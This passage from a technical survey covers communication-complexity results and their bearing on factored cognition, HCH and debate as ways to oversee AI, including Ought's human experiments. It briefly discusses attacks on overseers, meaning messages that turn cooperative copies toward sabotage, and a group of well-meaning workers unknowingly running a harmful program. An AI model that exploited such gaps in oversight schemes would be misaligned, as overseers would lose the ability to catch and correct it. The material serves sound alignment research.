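| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The combined move, called the commutator of α and β, is 1→3→2→5→4→1. It again passes through all five states, so the new list represents the AND with the right kind of cycle, and we can use it as part of a larger list.

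Switching from one five-state cycle to another and computing NOT add no instructions. To switch cycles, we relabel the states, which changes only the first and last instructions. To get NOT f, we add a backwards move along α to both rules of the last instruction, so that states stay put when f is 1 and move backwards when it is 0. OR follows from AND and NOT. Each level of the formula therefore makes the list at most four times as long, so a formula of depth d needs at most 4^d instructions.

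When d is a constant times log n, 4^d is a fixed power of n, so the list has polynomial length, though it can still be very long. The parity formula for 1,024 bits has depth 20, and Barrington's construction turns it into a list of 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, instructions. A reader with two states needs only 1,024 instructions to compute the same parity. The construction is more useful for problems such as deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1s, where the obvious method has to carry a count. It needs all five states because, with four or fewer, nesting commutators three levels deep always returns every state to where it started.

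### Short messages and total communication

Barrington's theorem is consistent with the cut bound because the state crosses the cut every time the chain moves from a bit on one side to a bit on the other. Each crossing carries at most three bits, so the chain needs at least about D(f)/3 crossings, or about 167,000 for the inner product of two 500,000-bit strings on opposite sides of the cut. In a tree that allows only 1,000 bits across an edge over the whole computation, a five-state chain would reach that limit after a few hundred crossings.

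Papakonstantinou and colleagues study how much a receiver needs to remember between messages. In their model, Alice sends Bob a series of messages, and Bob forgets each one before the next arrives, except for what he can record by keeping one of a few memory states. With no memory, he can only answer or wait for the next message, but that is enough to decide whether his million-bit number or Alice's is larger. Starting from the left, Alice sends each position and her bit there in a 21-bit message, and Bob answers at the first position where his bit is different.

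For the inner product of two million-bit strings, their lower bound implies that if Bob has no memory, he needs messages of at least 250,000 bits. With two memory states, 21-bit messages are again enough, because he can keep a running parity of the positions where both strings have a 1. But Alice sends a million of these messages, or 21 million bits in total, while sending her whole string would take only one million.

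Bob can compute any function that has formulas of logarithmic depth with five memory states and messages of about log n bits, however the input is divided between him and Alice. For each of Barrington's instructions, Alice sends the instruction's number and, if she holds the bit it reads, the value of that bit. For the list of 4^20 instructions, each message takes 41 bits.

### Evaluating a tree with little memory

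One worker can do the job of every node in a tree, one node at a time. The obvious method finishes one branch and keeps its answer while working on the next, so it stores about one answer for every level. In the tree evaluation problem, every leaf holds a value, and every other node holds a table that gives its value for each pair of values its two children can have. The worker has to find the value at the root. Stephen Cook and four colleagues, who introduced the problem, conjectured that no method needs much less memory than the obvious one. A proof would have shown that some problems solvable in polynomial time cannot be solved in logarithmic memory.

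The obvious method for evaluating a tree with log n levels and values of log n bits needs about (log n)² bits of memory. Cook and Mertz (2024), in *Tree Evaluation is in Space O(log n · log log n)*, showed that a constant times log n · log log n bits are enough. Their method reuses memory for new computations while it still holds old values.

Suppose two memory registers hold unknown numbers τ₁ and τ₂ that we must not lose, and we want the product of x₁ and x₂. We can add x₁ to the first register and x₂ to the second, but the product of the registers then also contains terms with τ₁ and τ₂. Cook and Mertz remove these terms by repeating the calculation with the old values multiplied by different powers of a number ω. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, with m = p − 1 and an ω whose powers include every non-zero number,

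Σ (ω^j τ₁ + x₁)(ω^j τ₂ + x₂) = −x₁x₂,

where j runs from 1 to m. For example, take p = 5, ω = 2, τ₁ = 3, τ₂ = 4 and x₁ = x₂ = 1. The four products are 3, 1, 0 and 0 modulo 5. They add up to 4, which is −1 modulo 5. In general, every term that contains an old value has a factor ω^j or ω^(2j), and these factors add up to zero over all the repetitions. After each repetition, the worker subtracts x₁ and x₂ again, so the old values survive. The same trick works for longer products, and so for any polynomial if p is large enough. Since a polynomial can reproduce any table, it works at every node.

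The method has to recompute values many times. Each repetition uses the children's values twice, once to add them and once to subtract them, so evaluating a node means computing each child's value 2m times. For a tree with 20 levels and 20-bit values, the obvious method stores about 400 bits. In the version in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026), the registers take 360 bits, not counting bookkeeping, and the worker reads each leaf about 3 × 10^38 times. The memory saving grows with the tree. With 1,000 levels and 1,000-bit values, the registers take 33,000 bits instead of a million.

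In general, the running time is about n^(log log n), which is more than polynomial. Asadi and Cleve make it polynomial by storing the values at the bottom of each group of levels instead of recomputing them. For any ε > 0, their method uses slightly more than (log n)^(1+ε) bits and takes time n^(1/ε + O(1)), so using less memory still takes more time.

The method also evaluates a node's polynomial on mixtures of real answers and leftover values. Cook and Mertz point out that it relies on every entry in a node's table, including entries for answers its children never give. A worker can do this with a table of numbers, but a person combining two written answers has no such table.

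Cook and Mertz also show that if the KRW conjecture is true, some problem solvable in logarithmic memory has no formulas of logarithmic depth. Their argument uses tree evaluation, which would then need formulas of more than logarithmic depth, although their method solves it in almost logarithmic memory.

### Simulating time in the square root of the space

A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, uses at most about t cells of memory in t steps. In 1975, Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that t/log t is enough for machines with several tapes. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) reduced this bound to a constant times √(t log t). For 10^12 steps, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 25 billion bits to about 6 million.

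Williams cuts the run into blocks of b steps. In one block, the machine can reach only a small part of each tape, so the block's result depends on a few earlier blocks and fits in about b bits. A block can be treated as a node that receives a few messages of about b bits, computes for b steps and passes on a message of the same length. The last block is the root of a tree whose height is about t/b. The direct method would store b bits at each level, or about t bits in all. Cook and Mertz's method needs only on the order of b + (t/b) log b bits, and choosing b near √(t log t) makes the two terms about equal.

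The simulation saves memory but takes longer, because the same block appears in many places in the tree and the worker recomputes it each time. For 10^12 steps, the tree has about 160,000 levels, and the number of nodes can be exponential in that height. Each message is also long, with about as many bits as the whole simulation stores. The theorem reduces the memory that one worker needs to evaluate the tree, but it does not reduce the communication between separate workers.

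Williams could not extend the result to machines that can jump to any memory address, unless the pattern of jumps is easy to compute in advance. In a circuit this pattern is fixed, so a worker can evaluate a circuit of s two-input gates in √s memory, up to logarithmic factors.

Randomised machines are harder to simulate because recomputing a block requires the same coin tosses, and storing all the tosses from a t-step computation could take t bits. Ben Daniel (2026) shows how to simulate these machines in a constant times t/√(log t) bits in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/√(log t)*. For 10^12 steps, this saves only a factor of about six.

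Williams's simulation also gives lower bounds on time, since some problems provably need a lot of memory. It implies that some problems solvable in memory proportional to n need nearly n² steps on a multitape machine. Majumdar (2026) recounts in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* that Wehar used the simulation to prove a nearly quadratic lower bound on the time needed to decide whether the finite automata in a list all accept a common string.

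A machine with a single tape is much weaker than one with several because it can carry information along the tape only in its current state. To compare two n-bit strings with n blank cells between them, it must carry about n bits across each of those cells, which takes time proportional to n². With two tapes, time proportional to n is enough. In 1968, Hopcroft and Ullman simulated t steps of a one-tape machine in √t space. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a new simulation that uses about t^(2/5) space. For 10^12 steps, this reduces the memory from a million bits to about 63,000, leaving out constants. It does not improve on Williams's result for machines with several tapes, because converting them to one tape can square the running time, and the new simulation would then need about t^0.8 space.

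### Readers whose fragments overlap

Rereading lets one worker see different parts of the input at different times. Overlapping fragments let several workers see the same part, and the cut argument can then fail.

Suppose three workers must check whether an order form, a delivery note and an invoice, each n bits long, all match. If each worker sees only one document, they must communicate at least n bits to be certain. Two bits are enough if each worker sees a different pair of documents, because one can announce whether the order form matches the delivery note and another whether the delivery note matches the invoice.

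Chandra, Furst and Lipton introduced the general version, the number-on-the-forehead model, in 1983. It has k players and k pieces of input, and each player sees every piece except their own, as if they wore it on their forehead. The players write messages on a board that everyone can read.

With two players, the inputs that lead to a given transcript form a rectangle. With more players, they form what Wang (2026), in *Randomized Lifting for One-Way Number-on-Forehead Communication*, calls a cylinder intersection. Changing only a player's own piece doesn't change that player's messages, so the set is an intersection of k sets, each unaffected by changes to one piece. Cylinder intersections can be much more complicated than rectangles. In the two-party equality table, every 1 needed its own rectangle, but all the inputs in which three documents match form a single cylinder intersection. Bounds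 are harder to prove because a proof has to account for all of these shapes.

Babai, Nisan and Szegedy found a way to do this for the generalised inner product. Each of the k pieces is an n-bit string, and the players want to know whether the number of positions where all k strings have a 1 is odd. Every position involves all k strings, and no player sees all of them.

As with two parties, the proof bounds the discrepancy. It removes the players' conditions one at a time with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each step squares the quantity being bounded, drops one player's condition and replaces that player's string with a pair of strings. After k − 1 steps, only one player's condition remains, and averaging over that player's string gives

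Disc ≤ (1 − 2^(−(k−1)))^(n/2^(k−1)).

With two players, this is 2^(−n/2), the same bound as before. The repeated squaring weakens the bound quickly as the number of players grows. For million-bit strings and a small fixed advantage over guessing, two players need about 500,000 bits, three need at least about 104,000, and five need at least about 5,800, while the bound for ten players is below six bits.

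The problem itself also becomes easier as the number of players, k, grows. Grolmusz found a protocol that takes on the order of k · n/2^k bits, which is about 19 for 20 players and million-bit strings, before constants. Recent lower bounds for other problems also shrink exponentially with k. *Exponential Separation of Quantum and Classical One-Way Numbers-on-Forehead Communication* (2026) uses a bound proportional to n/2^k, which becomes trivial at about log n players. Wang shows how to hide one party's input to a two-party problem in a generalised inner product so that the players save almost no communication, but the pieces must grow roughly as 2^k. For inputs with 101 possible values, each piece must contain 174 numbers when k is 3 and about 38,700 when k is 10.

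Theorists call this limit the log n barrier, and results about circuits help explain why it is hard to pass. Suppose an answer depends only on how many of M conditions hold, and each condition involves at most k − 1 bits. The bits of each condition lie in at most k − 1 pieces, so at least one player can see all of them. The players agree beforehand who will check each condition, and each announces how many of theirs hold, which takes about k log M bits in total. Håstad and Goldmann used this argument to connect the model to circuits. Yao, and later Beigel and Tarui, had shown that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with AND, OR, NOT and gates that count modulo a fixed number can be rewritten in this form, with k and log M both at most a fixed power of log n. A strong enough lower bound for a function with that many players would therefore prove that such circuits can't compute it.

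The same protocol shows why overlap helps, since any subproblem that involves few enough pieces fits inside some player's view. But a player in this model reads all but one of the k pieces, which is 95% of the input when there are 20 equal pieces. When each worker can read only a small part of the input, getting a similar benefit takes many more workers. Suppose each worker can read 1,000 words of a million-word file. Without overlap, 1,000 workers can cover it. Assigning a worker to every pair of 500-word passages takes 1,999,000 workers, and assigning one to every triple of 333-word passages takes about 4.5 billion.

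### Two readers with a common part

Shen's *Decomposition Complexity* studies a small tree in which two readers have overlapping views. The input has three parts, x, y and z. One reader sees x and y, the other sees y and z, and each sends a single message to a root that sees none of the input. The decomposition complexity of a function is the smallest total length of the two messages that always lets the root compute the function. Parity takes two bits, one from each reader. But if x and z are each slightly longer than the logarithm of the input length, a counting argument shows that almost every yes-or-no function needs nearly as many bits as the whole input.

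Suppose y is a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with one bit in each cell, x is a row number and z is a column number. The root has to learn the bit in that row and column. The first reader can send the whole row (1,024 bits) and the second can send the column number (10 bits), for a total of 1,034 bits instead of the table's 1,048,576.

Shen proves that the two readers need at least 1,024 bits in total. If we fix the table, the first reader has one message for each of the 1,024 rows and the second has one for each of the 1,024 columns. These messages determine every cell, so they must contain at least as many bits as the table, which has 1,024² bits. If the readers send u and v bits, then 1,024 × (u + v) is at least 1,024², so u + v is at least 1,024.

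Now suppose y is a list of 2^20 bits and x and z are 20-bit numbers. The root needs the entry at position x ⊕ z, the string with a 1 wherever x and z differ. Shen gives a protocol that uses far fewer bits than the list contains, on the order of n^0.92 for a list of n bits, even though neither reader can rule out any position.

Both readers know the list, so they can write it as a polynomial in the 20 bits of the position, with arithmetic modulo 2. Only 60,460 of its possible terms involve 14 or more of these bits, and one reader sends the coefficients of those terms. In the remaining terms, the readers replace each position bit with the sum of a bit of x and a bit of z and multiply out. Every resulting term has at most 13 factors, so it contains at most six bits of z or at most six bits of x. The first reader, who knows x, combines the terms with at most six bits of z into a polynomial in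 z alone and sends its coefficients, of which there are at most 60,460. The second reader, who knows z, does the same for the other terms, as a polynomial in x. They also send x and z, for a total of 181,420 bits, about a sixth of the list.

For this function, Shen's lower bound is only on the order of √n. Shen asks for an explicit function with a short x and z for which the two messages must grow in proportion to the length of y. A proof would have to rule out every way two readers can use the text they both know.

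## The argument over message limits in factored cognition, 2014–2020

The readers in these theorems can follow any protocol, but researchers who wanted to supervise AI with trees of human readers had to ask what people could do with short messages. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had been writing since 2014 about AI systems that act in ways a person would approve of after further thought. His essay *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016, describes an ideal version of that further thought.

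A person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody ever works on it. The process ends if he answers the questions he can and splits the others into smaller ones. Christiano agreed that if questions lead back to themselves, several solutions can fit the definition, and that some may be bad.

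Training might imitate this tree without anyone building it, because a model would learn to predict what a person says after consulting that same model. The tree could therefore be far too large to run. A reader asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had one day to think and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from "no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass each other pointers, which are short names for long texts. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

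### Why Christiano wanted small questions

Christiano's reason for limiting messages was security. In *Universality and security amplification*, he defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Adding more copies of the same person doesn't help, because an attack that works on one works on all of them. But if every copy sees only very simple questions, and no simple question is an attack, then an attacker has to find a more complex attack that works on the group as a whole.

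People can check simple questions by brute force. Someone who writes a new question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano expected a deliberate search to find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions seemed easy. He felt "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among 10^8 questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10^30.

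He also tried to say when a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a person who is asked for a random question produces Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

Half the time, the person produces a question by imagining a random larger question and picking one of its N subquestions. If a subquestion could come only from Q, its probability is at least μ(Q)/2N, so with N = 16 it can be up to log 32, or five, bits more complex than Q. If more than 32 equally likely questions could have led to the same subquestion, it is simpler than any of them. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. For subquestions to become simpler, each step therefore has to discard about five bits of information about the original question. Christiano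 wrote that this could not be the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

This requirement conflicts with the communication bounds. A subquestion is safer if it reveals less about the question above it, but computing a function with high communication complexity requires the two sides of a cut to exchange many bits. If each message must be small, they need many messages.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

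William Saunders, a University of Toronto student who later worked on Ought's experiments, noticed that people were using one name for two different proposals. In high-bandwidth oversight, each person has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much as that time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, everything a person sees, including the question and the answers that come back, must come from a fixed, finite set of inputs. They can pass other material along without looking at it.

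That set would be small by Christiano's figures, which range from 10^8 to 10^30 inputs. A choice among 10^8 inputs carries about 27 bits, and a choice among 10^30 carries about 100. Saunders calculated that this is equivalent to between two and about seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. If each message carries 27 bits, the functions of a million bits that need 333,332 bits across a cut require at least 12,346 messages across it.

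Because the set of possible inputs is finite, we could record what the person does with each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders argued that anyone who doubts that a huge number of copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it. He thought low bandwidth changed the nature of the proposal. With high bandwidth, an AI learns reasoning and common sense from people, but one corrupted copy could spread an attack to the rest. With low bandwidth, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly in tiny steps, and the AI learns those steps.

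Some abilities would be lost in the change. Christiano took an example from the computer scientist Wei Dai, in which a person has learned to translate French by seeing many examples and may be able to use this knowledge only by reading a sentence and letting a translation come to mind. If nobody may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and if the task is divided finely enough, the group may know no French and can only recommend a dictionary. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano proposed accepting such losses. The group could still consult outside experts, and he asked whether enough copies of this "impoverished overseer" could learn to use that help well.

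### Pointers

A person with a short message limit can't send a novel along with a question about its plot. Pointers solve this by letting the question contain a reference, such as "Why did the hero of [book 1] crash the car?" The recipient can open part of the book or pass the reference on. Ought built pointers into Mosaic, its web app for dividing questions.

Ought (2018) also reported on Affable, a prototype that reuses people's earlier steps when the same situation recurs. Derek Elkins, an Ought engineer, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After he worked through two small expressions by hand, the system could evaluate any other expression without further help. A tree with pointers can therefore run any program, but people still have to find a program that solves their problem.

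The lower bounds for divided inputs still apply when messages contain pointers. If Alice sends Bob a 20-bit pointer to a text that only she holds, Bob learns nothing new until he opens it, and whatever he then reads has to pass from Alice to him. The total communication includes those bits as well as the 20 in the pointer. Pointers save communication when a node only has to forward a text, or when the receiver needs only a small part of it.

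### Experiments with people

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, each with seven to ten participants. In all but one, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. At first, each person usually had 90 seconds for one piece of a question. This made people frantic, and the organisers came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, instead of limiting time. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so it finished only a few. Ought described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and thought the experiments had probably not reached the difficult part.

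In the same year, Ought tested whether programmers could solve problems in relay. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes how 103 programmers worked on math puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to someone who had not seen the problem. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

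The notes had no length limit, but the ten-minute time limit restricted how much anyone could read. One participant recalled spending the whole time reading ten pages of notes that had no clear next step. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of one wrong line of code that nobody found.

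Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than people working alone. A few players, spread thinly over the 40 problems, did most of the work, and the organisers did not run a rigorous comparison. According to Ought, some players could not have solved such problems even alone, so dividing the work was not necessarily the cause of a failure.

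The experiment closest to holistic judgement used film reviews by Roger Ebert. Ought (2020) asked experts to read a whole review and write a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges rated every step likely enough.

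Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. Of the 11 claims it accepted, 10 were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. These figures come from settings that the organisers chose after seeing the data, and with another setting accuracy was 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

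One error involved a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature. Other remarks in the review, including a mention of a college graduate, showed that they were older, but no quotation of about 200 characters captured all of this. The sentence "the activists are adults" would have been short enough, but the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. As with the two connector types, the restriction on the kind of message people could send mattered more than the limit on its length.

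Another review praised a film by describing its heroine's bad luck at length, but no single sentence gave much evidence of the film's quality. In a closer analysis of 12 true claims that the method had rejected, ambiguous or indirect evidence of this kind contributed to six of the rejections. Ought expected larger trees to help but had not tested them.

### Doubts about what short-lived workers can understand

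Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, asked Christiano how a group of people who each live for one day could invent an advanced method if they began the day knowing only arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no obvious everyday metaphor. He could see the group succeeding only if its members followed the rules of a larger program without understanding it. Their good intentions would not then make the program safe, because they could not tell whether it was using the technique for good or ill.

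Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning people can produce bad results. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a group that asks one person what the user wants and another which behaviour best satisfies that description. Both may answer honestly, but together they pursue the description as hard as they can, even if it is mistaken. He planned to combine workers while avoiding that kind of search. He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky over whether short-lived workers could reach advanced ideas was about how far thinking can be divided, and he proposed to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. He later argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise, including calculus, because different people can hold different parts of the formal description.

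Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, doubted that understanding works this way. He described it as millions of small processes that monitor for cues and interrupt when relevant. For example, a programmer may assume that code runs the same on Windows and Mac until a mention of a file path reminds them of an exception. He compared a worker in a factored scheme to someone who attends a meeting, presents a report and leaves, even if a later remark would have prompted them to speak.

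In communication terms, this worker is like the ledger holder who has to summarise the ledger before hearing the question. Another round can solve the problem, but only if somebody knows whom to ask. If nobody does, the root can send each new idea to every worker and ask whether it matters to them. Each reply can be one bit, but with 1,000 workers and 400-character ideas, the group reads 400,000 characters in total for every idea.

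John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued from his experience of large organisations that good ways of dividing a problem are scarce, and that people without expertise often can't tell which expert has done good work. Someone in the same discussion replied that HCH could spend over 99% of its effort on having independent teams criticise each other. Wentworth answered that someone who didn't already know a question was missing would not discover this by watching the teams. The bounds don't address this difficulty. D(f) is the number of bits exchanged under the best protocol available to a designer who knows f exactly, and it doesn't include the work of finding that protocol. People who divide a problem badly may therefore fail to solve it even when D(f) is low.

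Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, proposed that a good subproblem has a short solution, counting only the information the larger problem needs. An hour of thought about a chess position may produce many observations, but the answer to "how good is this bishop move?" may be one word. Similarly, three teams can each write 300,000 lines of a program if each has to know only a brief description of how the other parts behave.

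One reader objected by describing a problem whose answer is the bitwise XOR of two strings, each of which takes separate work to compute. These intermediate answers are long but easy to combine. Harth replied that splitting the output into halves would shorten these answers. If the workers keep splitting until each handles a single position, each combines only two bits, although the total communication still grows with the length of the strings.

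Harth also pointed out that some step always remains inside one person's head. In HCH, that step is solving a problem with the help of a machine that can solve slightly easier ones. He asked how the difficulty of this step grows with the difficulty of the whole problem. Adding levels can solve harder and harder problems if the step stays within what a person can do. If the step keeps getting harder, the tree stops improving once a person can no longer combine the answers.

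### Why HCH can reach PSPACE and EXP

Theoretical results about HCH seem to support the opposite conclusion. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows as a fixed power of the input length, with no limit on time. EXP, which includes all of PSPACE, is the class of problems it can solve in exponential time. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei compared supervision schemes with such classes in 2018, and Evan Hubinger worked out versions of this comparison for HCH in 2020.

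In one game, two players take turns setting n variables in a formula to 0 or 1. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force the formula to be true. Each node receives the formula and the choices so far, then passes one child the case where the next variable is 0 and another the case where it is 1. On the first player's turn, the node returns "yes" if either child does, while on the second player's turn both children must return "yes". After n levels, all the variables have values and a leaf can check the formula.

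Every answer is one bit long, and no question is much longer than the formula. Every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game of this kind with at most a polynomial increase in length, so HCH can solve all of them if its members follow the procedure. Conversely, if the tree's depth and message lengths are polynomial, one worker can evaluate it branch by branch in polynomial memory, so such trees can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

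With pointers, the same depth is enough for EXP. Suppose a computation takes 2^k steps and uses more memory than any message can hold. A node receives a pointer to the memory's current contents and asks one child to carry out the first half of the steps. The child returns a pointer to the new contents, and the node passes that pointer to a second child, which carries out the other half. After k levels, each leaf carries out a single step and changes only a small part of the memory. Exponentially deep trees can also reach EXP without pointers, by Yang, Srebro and Li's theorem on recursion.

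These results are compatible with the communication bounds because the two rest on different assumptions. In the game, every node can read the whole formula, so the input is not divided and the bounds do not apply. With 100 variables, the tree also has about 10^30 leaves. Even if Alice and Bob each held half of the formula, their one-bit messages could therefore cross the cut far more than the 333,332 times that the bound would require.

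HCH can be this large because it is an ideal for a model to imitate. The complexity results don't show that a model can learn to predict the answers of a tree with 10^30 leaves.

### Does communication complexity rule out holistic judgement?

None of the doubts above rests on a theorem. Communication complexity might seem to supply one. A holistic judgement, such as whether a novel is good, depends on everything in the text at once, so readers of separate parts would have to tell each other too much. For this argument to work, four premises must hold:

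- The judgement depends on the whole input.
- No node can read and hold the whole input.
- The communication cost is high under every partition that the designer could choose.
- Rereading is too expensive to make up for short messages.

Showing that a function depends on its whole input proves very little about how long the messages must be. Parity depends on every bit, yet one-bit messages are enough to compute it under every partition. The designer decides whether a node can hold the whole input. One person can easily read a 5,000-character film review, and the judges in the Ebert experiment saw only parts of it because Ought wanted to test the method.

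We can prove the premise about partitions only for a precisely defined function. The triangle problem needs communication proportional to the input length under every equal split, and so does almost every function. Nobody has defined "this novel is good" as a function of a string of letters, so we cannot apply such a proof to it. The judges' disagreement in the Ebert experiment suggests that for many judgements there may be no single function to define.

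The fact that almost all functions are hard doesn't show that a particular human judgement is hard. Almost all functions have no description much shorter than their full table. A judgement that a person can make has a far shorter description, because a complete description of the person's brain would be enough. Functions with such short descriptions are a vanishingly small fraction of the total, and they can be hard, like the triangle problem, or easy, like parity.

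The relay bound gives the minimum that rereading requires, measured in passes and length of notes. Whether that is too much depends on how much reading the designer can allow.

The relay bound also supports an argument in the opposite direction. Suppose an expert reads a novel once from beginning to end and then judges it. If s bits can describe what the expert remembers of the text at the end of each chapter, a relay whose notes record that memory can replace the expert. The relay reaches the same judgement, so s-bit messages are enough for reading the chapters in order. If the expert turns back to an earlier chapter, the relay can too, with one more message for each change of reader.

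A lower bound on communication in reading order is therefore also a lower bound on the expert's memory. Suppose someone proved that the readers of the first and second halves of a novel must exchange 100,001 bits to reach the expert's judgement. An expert who reads the novel once would have to remember at least 100,000 bits at the midpoint. At eight bits per character, this is 12,500 characters, or about 2,000 words of notes. A relay limited to 400 characters per note would need at least 17 passes through the novel.

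The argument shows that a suitable code for the notes exists, but not that anyone can write or read it. The expert may retain a feeling for a character's voice or a suspicion about the narrator, which another person may be unable to recover from a written note. In HCH the readers are copies of one person, so they start with the same knowledge and taste, and a note has to carry only what the text has added. Under low-bandwidth oversight, they may be unable to use even that shared knowledge and taste, as with the translator who can't see a whole sentence. If the expert retains more than about 100 bits, a reader who sees the whole note has more possible inputs than the number Christiano considered unsafe.

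A relay is also slower than a tree, because each reader has to wait for the one before. If the readers work at the same time, those with later chapters don't know what state the expert would be in at the start of them. Each reader could report how their chapter would change every possible state, but with s-bit states this takes s × 2^s bits, which is 24 bits for a 3-bit state and about 21 million for a 20-bit state.

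A deep tree can avoid the long reports if each node answers only whether a given part of the novel would take the expert from one memory state to another. The node tries every possible state at the midpoint and asks the same kind of question about each half. If the expert has 20 bits of memory and the novel has 1,024 chapters, a question takes only about 50 bits and an answer takes one, but the tree has about 10^63 leaves.

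## Checking an answer instead of computing it, 1986–2026

The tree with about 10^63 leaves is so large because its nodes try every memory state the expert might be in. Someone who had read the whole novel could instead write down the expert's state at the end of each of the 1,024 chapters, which takes 20,480 bits. Then 1,024 readers could check the list at the same time. Each needs only one chapter and the states before and after it, and reports whether the chapter leads from the first state to the second. If the list ends in the wrong state, at least one reader will find a step that doesn't follow.

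Checking an answer can therefore take much less work than computing it, even when each checker sees only part of the input. Proposals to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other rely on this difference.

### Certificates

In nondeterministic communication, someone who sees both inputs writes a message, called a certificate, to convince Alice and Bob that the answer is "yes". Alice checks it against x, Bob checks it against y, and they accept only if both checks pass. If the answer is "yes", they must accept at least one certificate, and if it is "no", they must reject every one. N¹(f) is the number of bits the certificates need in the worst case, and N⁰(f) is the corresponding number for certifying "no".

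A certificate can show that two sets have a common element by naming it. With a million possible elements, this takes 20 bits, and Alice and Bob each look the element up in their own set. Without the certificate, they would need to exchange about a million bits to be certain.

A certificate that two subsets of an n-element set are disjoint needs at least n bits. The input pairs accepted with a given certificate form a rectangle, so no two of the 2^n pairs in the fooling set for disjointness can share a certificate.

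Any problem that is hard to compute must be hard to certify for at least one of its answers. Aho, Ullman and Yannakakis proved in 1983 that D(f) is at most a constant times N⁰(f) × N¹(f). In their protocol, Alice and Bob keep a list of the "no" certificates that might still apply. The rectangle of a "yes" certificate can't overlap that of a "no" certificate, so the two share no rows or share no columns. If the answer is "yes", one party can therefore name a "yes" certificate that rules out at least half of the list. They repeat this until the list is empty and the answer must be "yes", or until neither party can name such a certificate and the answer must be "no". So if a function takes a million bits to compute, at least one of its answers needs certificates of about 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors.

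In 1986, Babai, Frankl and Simon organised such comparisons into classes modelled on those for ordinary computation. They counted a problem as easy if it takes at most a fixed power of log n bits of communication. P^cc contains the problems that are easy to compute without randomness, NP^cc those with short certificates for "yes", and coNP^cc those with short certificates for "no". Deciding whether two sets share an element is in NP^cc but not in coNP^cc. It is also the hardest problem in NP^cc, because any other problem in the class can be converted into it. Alice lists the certificates she would accept, Bob lists his, and the answer is "yes" exactly when the lists share an element.

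Babai, Frankl and Simon also let two opponents who both see x and y take turns writing parts of the certificate, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". This helps with problems such as the inner product, where a certificate for either answer needs about n bits if only one person writes it.

### A debate about parity

Suppose a judge can look up any bit in a string of 2^20 (about a million) bits but has time to read very few. Two debaters have read the whole string. The claimant says the number of 1s is even, and the critic disagrees.

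The claimant states the parity of each half, and loses at once if the two parities don't add up to the original claim. If the original claim is false, exactly one of the new claims is false, because two false ones would cancel out. The critic picks the false one, and the claimant splits that half in the same way. After 20 steps, only a single bit is in dispute, and the judge reads it.

With the string 10110101, which has five 1s, a debate about the false claim "even" could go like this.

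| Passage | Claim | Claimed parities of its halves | True parities | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10110101 | even | even, even | odd, even | left half |
| 1011 | even | odd, odd | odd, even | right half |
| 11 | odd | even, odd | odd, odd | left bit |

The claimant is now committed to the third bit being 0, but the judge sees that it is 1. A claimant who starts with the truth can state the correct parity every time, so the critic never has a false claim to pick.

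For the string of a million bits, the judge reads at most 42 bits: the opening claim, two bits for each step, and one bit of the string. For the inner product of two such strings, the judge reads one more bit, because the last claim concerns one bit from each string. If Alice and Bob hold the strings separately and have no help, they must exchange about a million bits, or about 500,000 if they are allowed some errors. The debate doesn't contradict that bound because both debaters have already read both strings.

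### AI safety via debate

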